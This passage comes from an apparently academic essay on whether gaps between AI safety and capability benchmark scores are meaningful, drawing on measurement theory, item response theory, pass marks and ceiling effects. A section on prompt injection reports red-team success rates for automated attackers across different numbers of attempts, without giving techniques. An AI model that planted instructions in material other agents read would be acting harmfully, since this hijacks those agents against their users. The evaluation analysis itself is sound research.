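"A has a larger gap than B" also meets Suppes and Zinnes's criterion, and it holds in every column of the table. "A is less balanced than B" does not meet it, because B's scores are further apart when tenth roots are used. Suppes and Zinnes accept that their criterion may be necessary but not sufficient, and here a gap claim can meet it without supporting the conclusion people usually draw.

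### Gaps in school test scores

Education researchers have argued about a similar problem for years. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) examines the claim that the reading gap between Black and White children in the United States grows in the early school years. It uses two long-running surveys, the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study and the Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. Researchers usually treat test scores in such surveys as interval scales, but Bond and Lang argue that the scores are ordinal. They applied order-preserving transformations to the scores and recalculated how the gap changed between kindergarten entry and third grade.

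In the survey of youths' children, plausible transformations turned a growing gap into a shrinking one. In the other survey, they greatly reduced the growth. Bond and Lang also calculated how far the results could move if they assumed only that the scores put children in order. In a follow-up paper, they called the resulting bounds "uninformative". The bounds allow either a small gap in kindergarten that then shrinks, or no gap in kindergarten and a growing one afterward.

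In *Test Score Gap Robustness to Scaling*, Yi Chang (2019) released a program for the World Bank that calculates such bounds for other data. The bounds for model A are easy to work out by hand. If its capability score stays at 0.90 and its safety score can be anything from 0 to 1, its gap can be anything from −0.10 to 0.90.

Comparing safety scores with capability scores is harder than the comparison Bond and Lang made. Their two groups of children took the same test, so any rescaling of the scores applied to both groups. Safety and capability scores come from different tests, so an analyst can rescale one without changing the other.

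Pass rates raise a related difficulty. Under No Child Left Behind, a US education law, states reported the percentage of pupils who were "proficient", meaning they scored above a chosen pass mark. Ho (2008) criticised the use of this statistic in *The Problem with "Proficiency"*. An invented example shows how it can mislead. Two groups of pupils have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and the first group's average is one standard deviation higher. Every pupil then improves by half a standard deviation, so the distance between their averages doesn't change.

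| Pass mark | Passing before | Passing after | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the groups' starting averages | 69% and 31% | 84% and 50% | Falls from 38 to 34 points |
| One standard deviation higher | 31% and 7% | 50% and 16% | Rises from 24 to 34 points |

An official who set the lower pass mark would report that the gap had narrowed, and one who set the higher mark would report that it had widened. Most safety benchmark scores are also percentages above a pass mark, so whether a gap between them appears to narrow or widen could also depend on where the mark is set.

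One response is to use statistics that depend only on order. *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (Ho, 2007) uses them to compare trends on states' own tests with trends on NAEP, a national test. *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests* (Ho, 2009) develops this approach into a general method. A simple statistic of this kind is the chance that a random pupil from one group outscores a random pupil from the other. In the invented example, it is 76% both before and after the improvement, regardless of the pass mark.

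AI researchers could compare progress on safety and capability without a common unit by pairing each newer model with each older one and reporting how often the newer model scores higher. If newer models scored higher in 90% of pairs on capability and 60% on safety, they would be more reliably ahead on capability. But these percentages wouldn't show how much either had improved. If the older models all had the same score, newer models that scored only slightly higher would still win every pair.

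### The case for doing the arithmetic anyway

Many statisticians think scale types are a poor guide to what people should do with data. The best-known objection is a parable, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953). A retired professor sells shirt numbers from a vending machine, and the freshman team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low. The professor insists that nobody can add football numbers, because they only identify players. A statistician adds them anyway. The machine's numbers have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, and the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. That is ten standard errors below the machine's mean, and a random draw would produce such a result less than 1% of the time, whatever the distribution. When the professor protests, the statistician replies that the calculation doesn't depend on what the numbers stand for.

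*On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, a reply in the same journal, remarked that Lord hadn't expressly stated the parable's purpose, and readers have drawn different lessons from it. The statistician is surely right about the machine, but the freshmen were complaining about the numerals on their shirts, and nobody claimed that a low number meant the player had less of some quality.

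Lord's reasoning also applies to A's pass rates. If each test had 400 items, the difference between 90% and 60% would be more than ten standard errors, so chance would be a poor explanation for it. An analyst can run that calculation without worrying about scale types. It shows that A passes a larger share of one kind of item than of the other, but the claim that A's safety lags behind its capability needs a further argument.

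Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* objects to statistical software that uses Stevens's types to guide users' choice of analysis, arguing that this ignores both the early criticisms of Stevens and decades of progress in data analysis. That is a good argument against forbidding people to average benchmark scores. Stevens was less strict than some of his followers. He granted a "pragmatic sanction" to averaging ordinal scores because it often leads to fruitful results, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

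Operationalism avoids the question of constructs. IEEE's *Measurement Theory* associates it with the physicist Percy Bridgman and describes it as identifying a quantity's meaning with the operations that measure it. An operationalist could say that "safety" means the pass rate on a particular safety benchmark, which makes A's 0.60 exact. But every benchmark would then define a different safety, so an operationalist would have to treat SafeWork-R1's very different scores on FLAMES and MM-SafetyBench as measurements of two unrelated properties. The claim that "safety" lags behind "capability" would only be about two lists of items.

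People who build educational tests often take a more practical view. As Moses recounts, Lord and Melvin Novick wrote in 1968 that they would treat some ordinal measurements as interval ones, and that the only meaningful way to evaluate this was by how useful the resulting scale was. By this standard, the gap between capability and safety scores would be worth reporting if, for example, it predicted which models later caused trouble, which would have to be shown with evidence from outside the scores.

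Assuming that scores give only an ordering may also be too pessimistic. If three models score 0.60, 0.90 and 0.91 on a test, most people would guess that the last two are closer to each other than the first two are. An order-preserving transformation could make the distance between 0.90 and 0.91 the larger one, but there would rarely be a good reason to think that transformation is right. This is a fair objection to the widest bounds, including those for A's gap, but it is weaker against mild transformations. The transformations that reversed the trend in Bond and Lang's data were plausible, and a square root was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

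### Interval scales with separate units

Researchers can sometimes build an interval scale out of order alone. Moses traces the idea, conjoint measurement, to work by Luce and Tukey in 1964. It applies when an outcome depends on two factors whose effects simply add up. Suppose that each model has some amount of caution m, that each kind of harmful request has some value r for how easy it is to resist, and that models hold back more often when m + r is larger. Now suppose the pass rates of three models on three kinds of request show that

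m₁ + r₂ ≥ m₂ + r₁ and m₂ + r₃ ≥ m₃ + r₂.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling m₂ and r₂, which appear on both sides, gives

m₁ + r₃ ≥ m₃ + r₁.

This condition is called double cancellation. If it holds, model 1 will hold back on the third kind of request at least as often as model 3 does on the first kind, which an analyst can check using only the order of the pass rates. If this and some related conditions hold across a rich enough set of models and requests, the order fixes m except for its unit and zero, so m is an interval scale.

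The conditions can fail, for example when a developer trains a model to resist a particular jailbreak. That model might withstand an attack that defeats more cautious models but fail against milder attacks, so no single value of m could describe its caution.

The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, has a similar additive structure, in which a person's chance of passing an item depends only on the difference between their ability and the item's difficulty. Researchers have treated the model as a statistical version of conjoint measurement, but Moses reports that it doesn't always fit real test data well. When it doesn't, test makers may have to choose between a scale that satisfies measurement theory and a model that describes how people answered.

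Even if both tests passed, each would have its own unit and its own zero, so their scores still couldn't be compared directly. Height and weight can't be either, even though both are ratio scales, which is more than the Rasch model provides. A person who is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 80 kilograms has a larger number for height than for weight. In inches and pounds, the numbers are 71 and 176, so weight is now the larger, although only the units have changed. Suppes and Zinnes show that the sum of a person's height and weight has no meaning, and subtraction fails for the same reason.

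They add that such sums can be meaningful when the units are fixed and only the zero of each scale is arbitrary. But there is no fixed rate for converting units of safety into units of capability.

Rasch analyses usually report every scale in "logits", but this does not give safety and capability a common unit. A rise of one logit multiplies the odds of passing each item on a test by about 2.7. An analyst could therefore compare how much a model's odds of passing improved on a safety test and a capability test, but that would not compare the underlying changes in safety and capability. Z-scores and equating, two common ways of putting different tests on one scale, need assumptions of their own.

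Bond and Lang's follow-up suggests how a real exchange rate between scores might work. They rescaled children's test scores by the education that children with those scores later attained, which gave the scores a unit from outside the test. They found that a few measures of family background largely explained the gap in every grade. Safety and capability scores would need a similar outcome that both affect, such as the money people gain and lose by using a model. An analyst with good records of that outcome could work out how many points on a capability test have the same effect as one point on a safety test, although the answer might differ between a coding assistant and a medical chatbot.

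## How item difficulty and scoring rules set a percentage

Even if two tests had a common unit, a model could score lower on one because its items were harder. P2, the premise that equal scores reflect equally demanding items, rules this out. What makes one item harder than another is clear within a single test but much less clear between a safety test and a capability test. The people who run a safety test also set much of its difficulty themselves when they choose an attacker, a number of attempts and a pass mark.

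### The two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the properties of items and the strength of test-takers together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted its two-parameter version to their eight safety benchmarks. It gives a model's chance of passing an item as

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the model's latent trait, which analysts can't observe directly but infer from its pattern of answers. The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level, and e is a constant, about 2.718. As *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) emphasises, this formula puts test-takers and items on the same scale, so a model passes more than half the time whenever θ is above b.

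Suppose a model has ability θ = 1 on both a capability test and a safety test, and every item has discrimination a = 1. If the capability items all have difficulty b = −1, then a(θ − b) = 2 and the model passes 88% of them. If the safety items all have b = 2, then a(θ − b) = −1 and it passes 27%. The 61-point gap comes entirely from the difference in item difficulty, and swapping the two difficulties would reverse the scores.

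Discrimination also affects the size of the gap. With a = 0.5 on every item, the same model would score 73% and 38%, and with a = 2 it would score 98% and 12%. Differences like this are plausible, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varies about tenfold within each of their benchmarks.

Model A's scores of 0.90 on the capability test and 0.60 on the safety test could both reflect the same ability (θ = 1) if all items had discrimination a = 1, the capability items had difficulty b = −1.2 and the safety items had difficulty b = 0.6.

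### Why "θ = 1 on both" is a convention

Comparing the two values of θ instead of the percentages does not solve the problem, because the formula contains only the difference θ − b. Adding the same number to every θ and every b on a test therefore leaves all its predictions unchanged. The 27% on the safety test fits θ = 1 with b = 2, but it fits θ = −2 with b = −1 equally well. In the second case, the safety items have the same nominal difficulty as the capability items and the model has a much lower trait value. No amount of data from the test could distinguish the two cases. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves the predictions unchanged.

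Analysts therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. According to *Item Response Theory* (2021), an overview of these models, they usually set the trait's mean to 0 and its variance to 1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do this separately for each benchmark, so a model with θ = 1 is roughly one standard deviation above the average model on that benchmark. A model with θ = 1 on two benchmarks is about equally far above its peers on both, but all of the models could still be dangerously unsafe.

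*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) states that a scale's origin and unit "must be fixed by something outside the data". The research group Epoch AI does this openly for its capability index, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale using the method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in its *Methodology*, and its *FAQ* says that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". If someone built a safety index and set the same two models at 130 and 150, each model's safety score would equal its capability score, however it had performed on the safety tests.

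IRT can make results from different items comparable when the items measure a single trait. Two models can answer different items from the same safety benchmark and still get comparable estimates of θ, because the calibration allows for how hard each model's items were. Epoch AI can likewise compare a model that took only easy capability tests with one that took only hard ones, provided enough other models link the tests. But this method doesn't make estimates of two different traits comparable. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) shows that even when two groups take the same test, fixing a scale within each group does not put the groups on a common scale. That takes further assumptions, such as that some items work identically for both groups. A safety test and a capability test have no items in common, so they can't be linked in this way.

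Wallmark and Wiberg (2025), in *The Bit Scale*, propose a scale whose unit is the same for every test, but scores on it still depend on the items. The scale adds up the changes in a test-taker's expected uncertainty of response from the lowest trait level to the test-taker's own. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin, and an item with no guessing contributes up to 2 bits. In the worked example, the model would get 1.47 bits on each capability item and 0.84 on each safety item, or 74% and 42% of the maximum. The gap shrinks from 61 percentage points to about 32, but it still comes entirely from the choice of items. Wallmark and Wiberg tie their scale to the items on purpose and don't present a bit as an amount of the trait itself.

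### The mix of tasks in Libra-Leaderboard

Real safety scores combine tasks of very different difficulty. Li and colleagues averaged the scores on each of Libra-Leaderboard's safety tasks across its 26 models, and the averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.99. A third of the tasks averaged above 0.9, and an evaluator who used only those would report that the average model is more than 90% safe. An evaluator who used only the hardest task would report 31%. If the average capability score were 75%, safety would be ahead of capability in the first report and far behind it in the second.

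A less extreme change in the mix of tasks can also reverse the gap between safety and capability scores. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on easy safety tasks, 0.75 on medium ones and 0.40 on hard ones, and has a capability score of 0.75. With equal numbers of each task, its safety score is 0.70, below its capability score. If half the tasks are easy, 30% medium and 20% hard, its safety score is 0.78, above its capability score. Nobody has a principled way to choose the proportions. Libra's models handled direct risky requests somewhat better than adversarial attacks, so its split of 33 direct-request datasets to 18 adversarial ones raises the safety score a little compared with an even split.

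The overall percentage also depends on how datasets are weighted. Libra's safety datasets range from 40 items to 90,000, and four of the 57 hold more than half of all the items. If an analyst pooled the items, those four would largely determine the safety score. If every dataset counted equally, one item in the smallest would count as much as 2,250 in the largest.

Low averages on these safety tasks could mean that the tasks are hard or, as someone who thinks safety lags might argue, that the models are unsafe. Li and colleagues say only that the averages "may indicate the difficulty of tasks". The scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations, since a low θ and a high b produce the same failures. The same ambiguity applies to capability, where models could fail mathematics problems because the problems are hard or because the models aren't good enough at mathematics. To decide between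 them, we might use a reason from outside the scores to think that any acceptable model should pass these particular items. We have a strong reason for some safety items, since a model shouldn't help anyone poison a relative. But that is a standard for judging the safety score without reference to the capability score.

### Adversaries and the number of attempts

Many safety tests include an adversary, a person or program trying to make the model fail, and the same scenario gets harder when the adversary is more skilled or has more tries. Most capability tests have no adversary. A mathematics problem, for example, stays the same however the model answers it.

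Suppose each attack on a model has an independent 2% chance of succeeding. If an item counts as safe only when every attack on it fails, the model is safe on 98% of items after one attack per item and on about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) after a hundred. The size of this drop depends heavily on the attacks being independent. The table compares this model with another whose failures all occur in a tenth of the items, where each attack succeeds 20% of the time.

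| Attempts per item | Safe items, failures spread evenly | Safe items, failures concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 91% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

A one-attempt score can't distinguish these two models, and it can't be converted into a hundred-attempt score unless the distribution of failures is known. Real results fall between the two. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent and the items equally vulnerable, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

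Some developers now publish results for several limits on the number of attempts. Anthropic does so in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the testing report that accompanies the model. The tests cover prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The figures below give the chance that every attempt fails, so a higher figure is better.

| Attempts allowed | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
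|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 96.4% | 95.1% |
| 15 | 99.0% | 95.2% | 93.5% |

Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 is half a point at one attempt and 5.5 points at fifteen. If a chart showed either row beside a capability score, readers would see a different gap and a different amount of progress between the two versions. The scenarios matter as well. In its earlier system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported 98.0% at fifteen attempts on 28 scenarios. The later figure of 95.2% comes from an enlarged set of 37. (Anthropic had also started to redirect some requests to an older model during these tests, so the new scenarios may not explain the whole drop.)

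The choice of attacker had a much larger effect. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards.

| | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
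| Attempts that failed | 99.7% | 80.5% |
| Scenarios in which all 200 attempts failed | 82.5% | 10% |

Any of the four numbers could be reported as the model's safety score on the same set of scenarios. The top row is an average over attempts, while the bottom row is closer to a worst case, because a single successful attempt fails the scenario. Next to a capability score of 75%, three of the four numbers make the model look safer than it is capable, and the other makes it look alarmingly unsafe.

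A stronger attacker also lowers some scores more than others. The older attacker succeeded slightly more often against Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning on (0.3% of attempts) than with it off (0.15%), though the difference is small enough to be chance. The stronger attacker succeeded in 19% of attempts with reasoning on and 40% with it off. An evaluator with only the older attacker would have had no evidence that extended reasoning protects the model.

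It is hard to say which budget is right. Anthropic calls its test deliberately permissive to the attacker, since real attackers usually can't practise on the target system and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But Anthropic also notes in the same system card that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises it. A company worried about a persistent intruder could reasonably use different rows of these tables from a company worried about bulk email.

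Developers don't share a convention for reporting prompt-injection results. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 at several limits on the number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. Results also depend on the test setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt when the model operated a computer through its screen.

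When capability tests allow repeated attempts, they usually count a task as solved if any attempt works. Extra attempts therefore raise capability scores, but they lower safety scores if a single unsafe response fails the item. Over a hundred independent attempts per item, a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve about 87% of the problems, while a model with a 2% chance of responding unsafely on each attempt would pass only 13% of the safety items. An evaluator who allowed the same number of attempts on both tests, perhaps for fairness, would therefore get a 74-point gap from identical 2% rates.

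### Where the scoring rule puts the zero

The number a model gets for having none of the trait isn't always 0. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns about 25%. The three-parameter version of IRT adds this floor as γ (gamma):

P(pass) = γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* describes γ as the success that comes from the response format rather than the trait. Subtracting γ from a score and rescaling the result to the full range gives (score − γ)/(1 − γ). If models A and B took a four-option capability test (γ = 0.25), their scores of 0.90 and 0.75 would become 0.87 and 0.67. Model B, which looked balanced, would then score higher on safety than on capability.

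Guessing keeps a model that knows nothing about weapons from getting a near-perfect safety score on tests that score hazardous knowledge in reverse. WMDP's questions have four options, so such a model gets about 25% right and an oriented safety score of about 0.75. It can score higher only by choosing wrong answers more often than chance, which takes some knowledge. If it also guessed on an ordinary four-option capability test, it would score about 0.25. The gap, capability minus safety, would be about −0.50, making the model appear far more safe than capable. Refusal benchmarks don't have this guessing floor, although a model that always behaves unsafely can still earn points on some safety tests.

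Judges can also create a floor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether adding γ improved the fit on each of their eight benchmarks, and by their main criterion it did so only on HarmBench. They think this is probably because the judge is lenient on some items, so even a model with very little of the trait sometimes passes. A lenient judge would raise safety scores most for the least safe models.

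The pass mark is a more visible choice. Suppose a judge rates 100 of model A's replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is completely safe. Sixty replies get a 5, twenty get a 4, ten get a 3, five get a 2 and five get a 1. The safety score is 0.60 if only a 5 passes and 0.80 if a 4 also passes, while the capability score stays at 0.90.

| Scoring rule | A's safety score | A's gap |
|---|---|---|
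| Pass only with a 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Pass with a 4 or 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Partial credit, with a mark of 1 worth 0 and a 5 worth 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Average mark divided by 5 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The last rule gives even the worst reply a fifth of a point, so the lowest possible score is 0.20. IRT models for partial credit, which Wallmark and Wiberg also describe, give an item a separate threshold for each step up the marking scale, so an item marked from 1 to 5 has four thresholds. By choosing a pass mark, an evaluator in effect chooses which step sets the item's difficulty. Raising the pass mark can make every item harder without changing the requests.

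A worst-case rule could lower the score much further. If the 100 replies were five replies to each of 20 requests, and a request counted as safe only when all five earned a 5, A's score could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0. It would be 0.60 if the 40 imperfect replies all came from eight requests, and 0 if every request had at least one.

Cut-offs also make scores less stable when many replies fall close to them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the same models on the same items more than once. On Do-Not-Answer, where a trained classifier judges the replies, a typical model's results changed on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where the judge applies a threshold to a similarity score, they changed on 25%. The two benchmarks also use different items, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall percentage, but an evaluator comparing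 two models item by item would see a lot of noise.

### Matching difficulty with human help

Evaluators could match safety and capability items by difficulty. Experts could rate how demanding each item is, or testers could give both sets to people and keep pairs with the same pass rate. If half of the people tested solve a certain mathematics problem and half fall for a certain scam, the two items would count as equally difficult.

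Human pass rates are a better measure of difficulty for some safety items than for others. People fall for scams and believe common misconceptions, so evaluators can measure how often people pass tests of truthfulness and resistance to manipulation. But almost anyone can refuse to write a scam message, and whether they do depends on their values and perhaps on how much they are being paid. If evaluators kept only the safety items that half of people fail, they would discard many of the most obviously harmful requests, which are the ones most people want a model to refuse. Expert ratings of difficulty avoid that problem, but an expert would still need to explain why declining a particular request is as hard as solving a particular equation.

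Items that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. An item shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another with the same amount of the trait being measured. Testing researchers can often detect this when it affects only a few items. But *Differential Item Functioning* shows that if every item is harder for one group by the same amount, the differences in difficulty between items do not change. Suppose all safety items are harder in this way for language models than for equally cautious people, perhaps because a model cannot check who is asking. The results would look the same as if the models were less cautious.

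Matching the items by difficulty would show how model A compares with particular people on particular tasks. If people passed 50% of the items on each test and A passed 90% of the capability items and 60% of the safety items, A would be ahead of those people by 40 points on capability and 10 on safety. This is more informative than the original gap because it names a reference group, but the result would depend on that group. Mathematicians would find the capability items easier, and bank staff with fraud training would find the scams easier. Matching wouldn't show that A has less safety than capability, just as beating most of the office at chess but only half of it at running wouldn't show that a person has less stamina than skill.

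## Ceiling effects and scores near 100%

No model can score above 100%. When most scores are near that maximum, a test is less able to measure how the models differ, which testing researchers call a ceiling effect. P3 is the premise that neither score is compressed in this way. Scores on both kinds of test often are, and rarely to the same degree, so the gap between a safety score and a capability score depends partly on how much room each test leaves for scores to rise.

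### How a ceiling creates or hides a gap

The two-parameter model from the last section shows the compression. Suppose two models have trait values of 3 and 5, and every item has a discrimination of 1. On items with difficulty 0, they score 95% and 99%. On items with difficulty 4, they score 27% and 73%. The same difference in trait value produces a gap of 4 percentage points on the easy items and 46 on the hard ones.

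If the easy test measures capability and the hard one measures safety, a ceiling can make safety seem to catch up. A model family that rises from 3 to 5 on both traits would go from 95% to 99% on capability and from 27% to 73% on safety. The gap between its two scores would shrink from 68 points to 26, although each trait rose by two units on its own scale.

When scores on both tests are near 100%, a small difference between them can hide a large difference in failure rates. A model that scores 99% on capability and 97% on safety fails three times as often on the safety items, even though its scores differ by only two percentage points.

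### Points, failures and log-odds

The apparent size of an improvement near the ceiling depends on the scale used. A common alternative to percentage points is the log-odds, or logit, of a pass rate p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Yardstick | 95% to 99% | 50% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 4 | 20 |
| Cut in failures | Fivefold (5% to 1%) | 1.7-fold (50% to 30%) |
| Logits gained | 1.65 | 0.85 |

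The second improvement is five times as large in points, but the first is about twice as large in logits. If a service receives a million harmful requests, the first improvement prevents 40,000 failures and the second prevents 200,000, so points are the natural unit for counting failures. An attacker who sends one request after another might care more about the ratio of the failure rates before and after the improvement. If attempts are independent, the first improvement raises the average number of requests needed to succeed from 20 to 100, while the second raises it from 2 to about 3.3.

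The choice also affects the comparison between models A and B from the running example. A leads B by 15 points on capability (0.90 to 0.75) and trails by 15 on safety (0.60 to 0.75), so the two gaps look equal. In logits, A leads by 1.10 on capability and trails by 0.69 on safety.

Converting scores to logits undoes some of the compression, but it also magnifies noise. On a 100-item test, going from 98 passes to 99 adds 0.70 logits, about as much as going from 50 passes to 67, yet one misjudged reply could cause the change from 98 to 99. A perfect score has no finite logit, so an analyst has to add an assumption to place it on the scale.

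### Crowded safety benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks and found that scores clustered near the top much more on some benchmarks than on others.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Models scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 67 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 19 |
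| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | Some |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | None |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | None |
| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | None |

Anthropic Red Team consists of dialogues in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The 67 models that score above 0.95 on it look nearly identical, but their estimated latent safety ranges from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that models with scores such as 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of latent safety.

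Those two scores correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure in 1,000 items. Their plain logits already differ by 3.80, so much of the separation probably comes from stretching the top of the scale. The trait estimates use some extra information by giving more weight to items that discriminate well. But they rank the models in nearly the same order as the raw scores, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

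The estimates at the top also depend on a prior, an assumption about which trait values are likely before anyone looks at the replies. Spagliardi and colleagues used a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their estimate of θ is the value that satisfies

Σ a(x − P) = θ

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, P is the predicted chance of a pass, a is the item's discrimination, and the sum runs over all the items. The left side is how far the model outperforms the prediction, and the right side is the prior's pull towards 0. Without the prior, the estimate for a model that passed every item would be infinite.

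A simplified test shows how much this matters. It has 1,000 items, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

| Failures in 1,000 | Estimate with prior's standard deviation at 1 | Standard error | Estimate with prior's standard deviation at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.03 | 0.15 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 5.09 | 0.38 | 5.99 |
| 0 | 5.25 | 0.40 | 6.43 |

Widening the prior barely changes the estimate for the model with 43 failures, but it raises the other two by about a unit. The order stays the same, but the distances near the top depend on an assumption that can't be tested with the replies. The bell curve that Spagliardi and colleagues chose gives values above 6.06 a chance of less than one in a billion. It therefore lowers the estimates for the safest models the most, and their traits could be even more spread out than estimated.

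Few items give much information about these models. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has an even chance of passing. An item with difficulty 0 gives about 70 times as much information about a model at θ = 1.2 as about one at θ = 6. The estimates for the safest models therefore depend mainly on the hardest items, whose difficulty is itself uncertain when only a few models fail them. Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error but don't report errors for individual models, so it is hard to know how many of the 67 models really differ.

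Their experiments with smaller tests give more direct evidence that crowding loses information. They drew random subsets of items and checked how well the subset scores reproduced the ranking of held-out models on the whole benchmark. The average rank correlation was 0.93 with 38 random items from AIR-Bench 2024, but only 0.78 with 51 from Anthropic Red Team. Crowding is a problem even for people who use only the order of the scores, because a few chance failures can change a model's rank when dozens of models are within 43 items of each other.

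The three benchmarks with no scores above 0.95 show that not all safety tests have ceiling effects. But 0.95 is a poor cut-off for WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, because models that guess every answer would score around 0.75 instead of near 1.

### Saturation on capability benchmarks

Capability benchmarks have ceiling effects too. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them tests of capability, though AIR-Bench and TruthfulQA were included. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that level, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model might still score clearly higher.

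Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with the expected noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 with very high saturation (0.9 or more).

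Models have clearly reached a ceiling on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, giving an index of 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, the index was 0.99 although the top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe the LiveBench result as stagnation. The index measures only how close the scores are to each other, so not all of the 29 benchmarks are examples of models reaching a ceiling.

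The count also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise. Very large benchmarks would otherwise have tiny standard errors, so they replaced the number of items with its square root. MATH-500 is thus treated as having about 22 items. With all 500, its standard error would fall from 3.4 points to 0.7 and its index from 0.92 to 0.14, which they would class as low. Across the 60 benchmarks, using the full number of items left only 18% in the same saturation category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less (ρ = 0.92), so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

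Saturation of a valid test can also mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Developers presumably want their models to reach 100% on a test of refusing plainly harmful requests. Scores of 100% would then accurately describe how the models handle those requests, but they couldn't show which model would handle harder ones better.

### A panel with narrow capability and wide safety

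When models score near the maximum on a capability test, safety can seem to vary more between them than capability does. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) converts public evidence on ten models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 4, to scores between 0 and 1, where higher is always better. The table adds the range of each column in logits.

| Indicator | Lowest | Highest | Range in points | Range in logits |
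|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.86 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Resisting one attack attempt | 0.70 | 0.95 | 25 | 2.10 |
| Resisting 100 attack attempts | 0.15 | 0.52 | 37 | 1.81 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 0.65 | 0.88 | 23 | 1.37 |
| Privacy | 0.38 | 0.78 | 40 | 1.76 |

Ulurmak and Kurban say the contrast between tightly clustered capability scores and more spread-out safety scores illustrates their hypothesis that capability and safety diverge. On the 100-attempt measure, safety scores vary about six times as much as capability scores in percentage points, but only about three times as much in logits. Compression near 100% could therefore explain a good part of the contrast.

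A ceiling slightly below 100% could account for the whole difference in spread between the panel's safety and capability scores. Suppose the ten models' traits range from 0 to 1.8 on both tests, and every item has a discrimination of 1. If the safety items have a difficulty of 1.73, the safety scores range from 0.15 to 0.52. If the capability items have a difficulty of −2.5, but 7% of them have a wrong answer key and no model can pass them, the capability scores range from 0.86 to 0.92. These hypothetical tests reproduce both of the panel's ranges, even though the models differ as much in safety as in capability.

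The real models may still vary more in safety than in capability, perhaps because developers put very different amounts of work into safety. The choice of models may also matter, since a panel of well-known systems leaves out most weak ones and so narrows the range of capability. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

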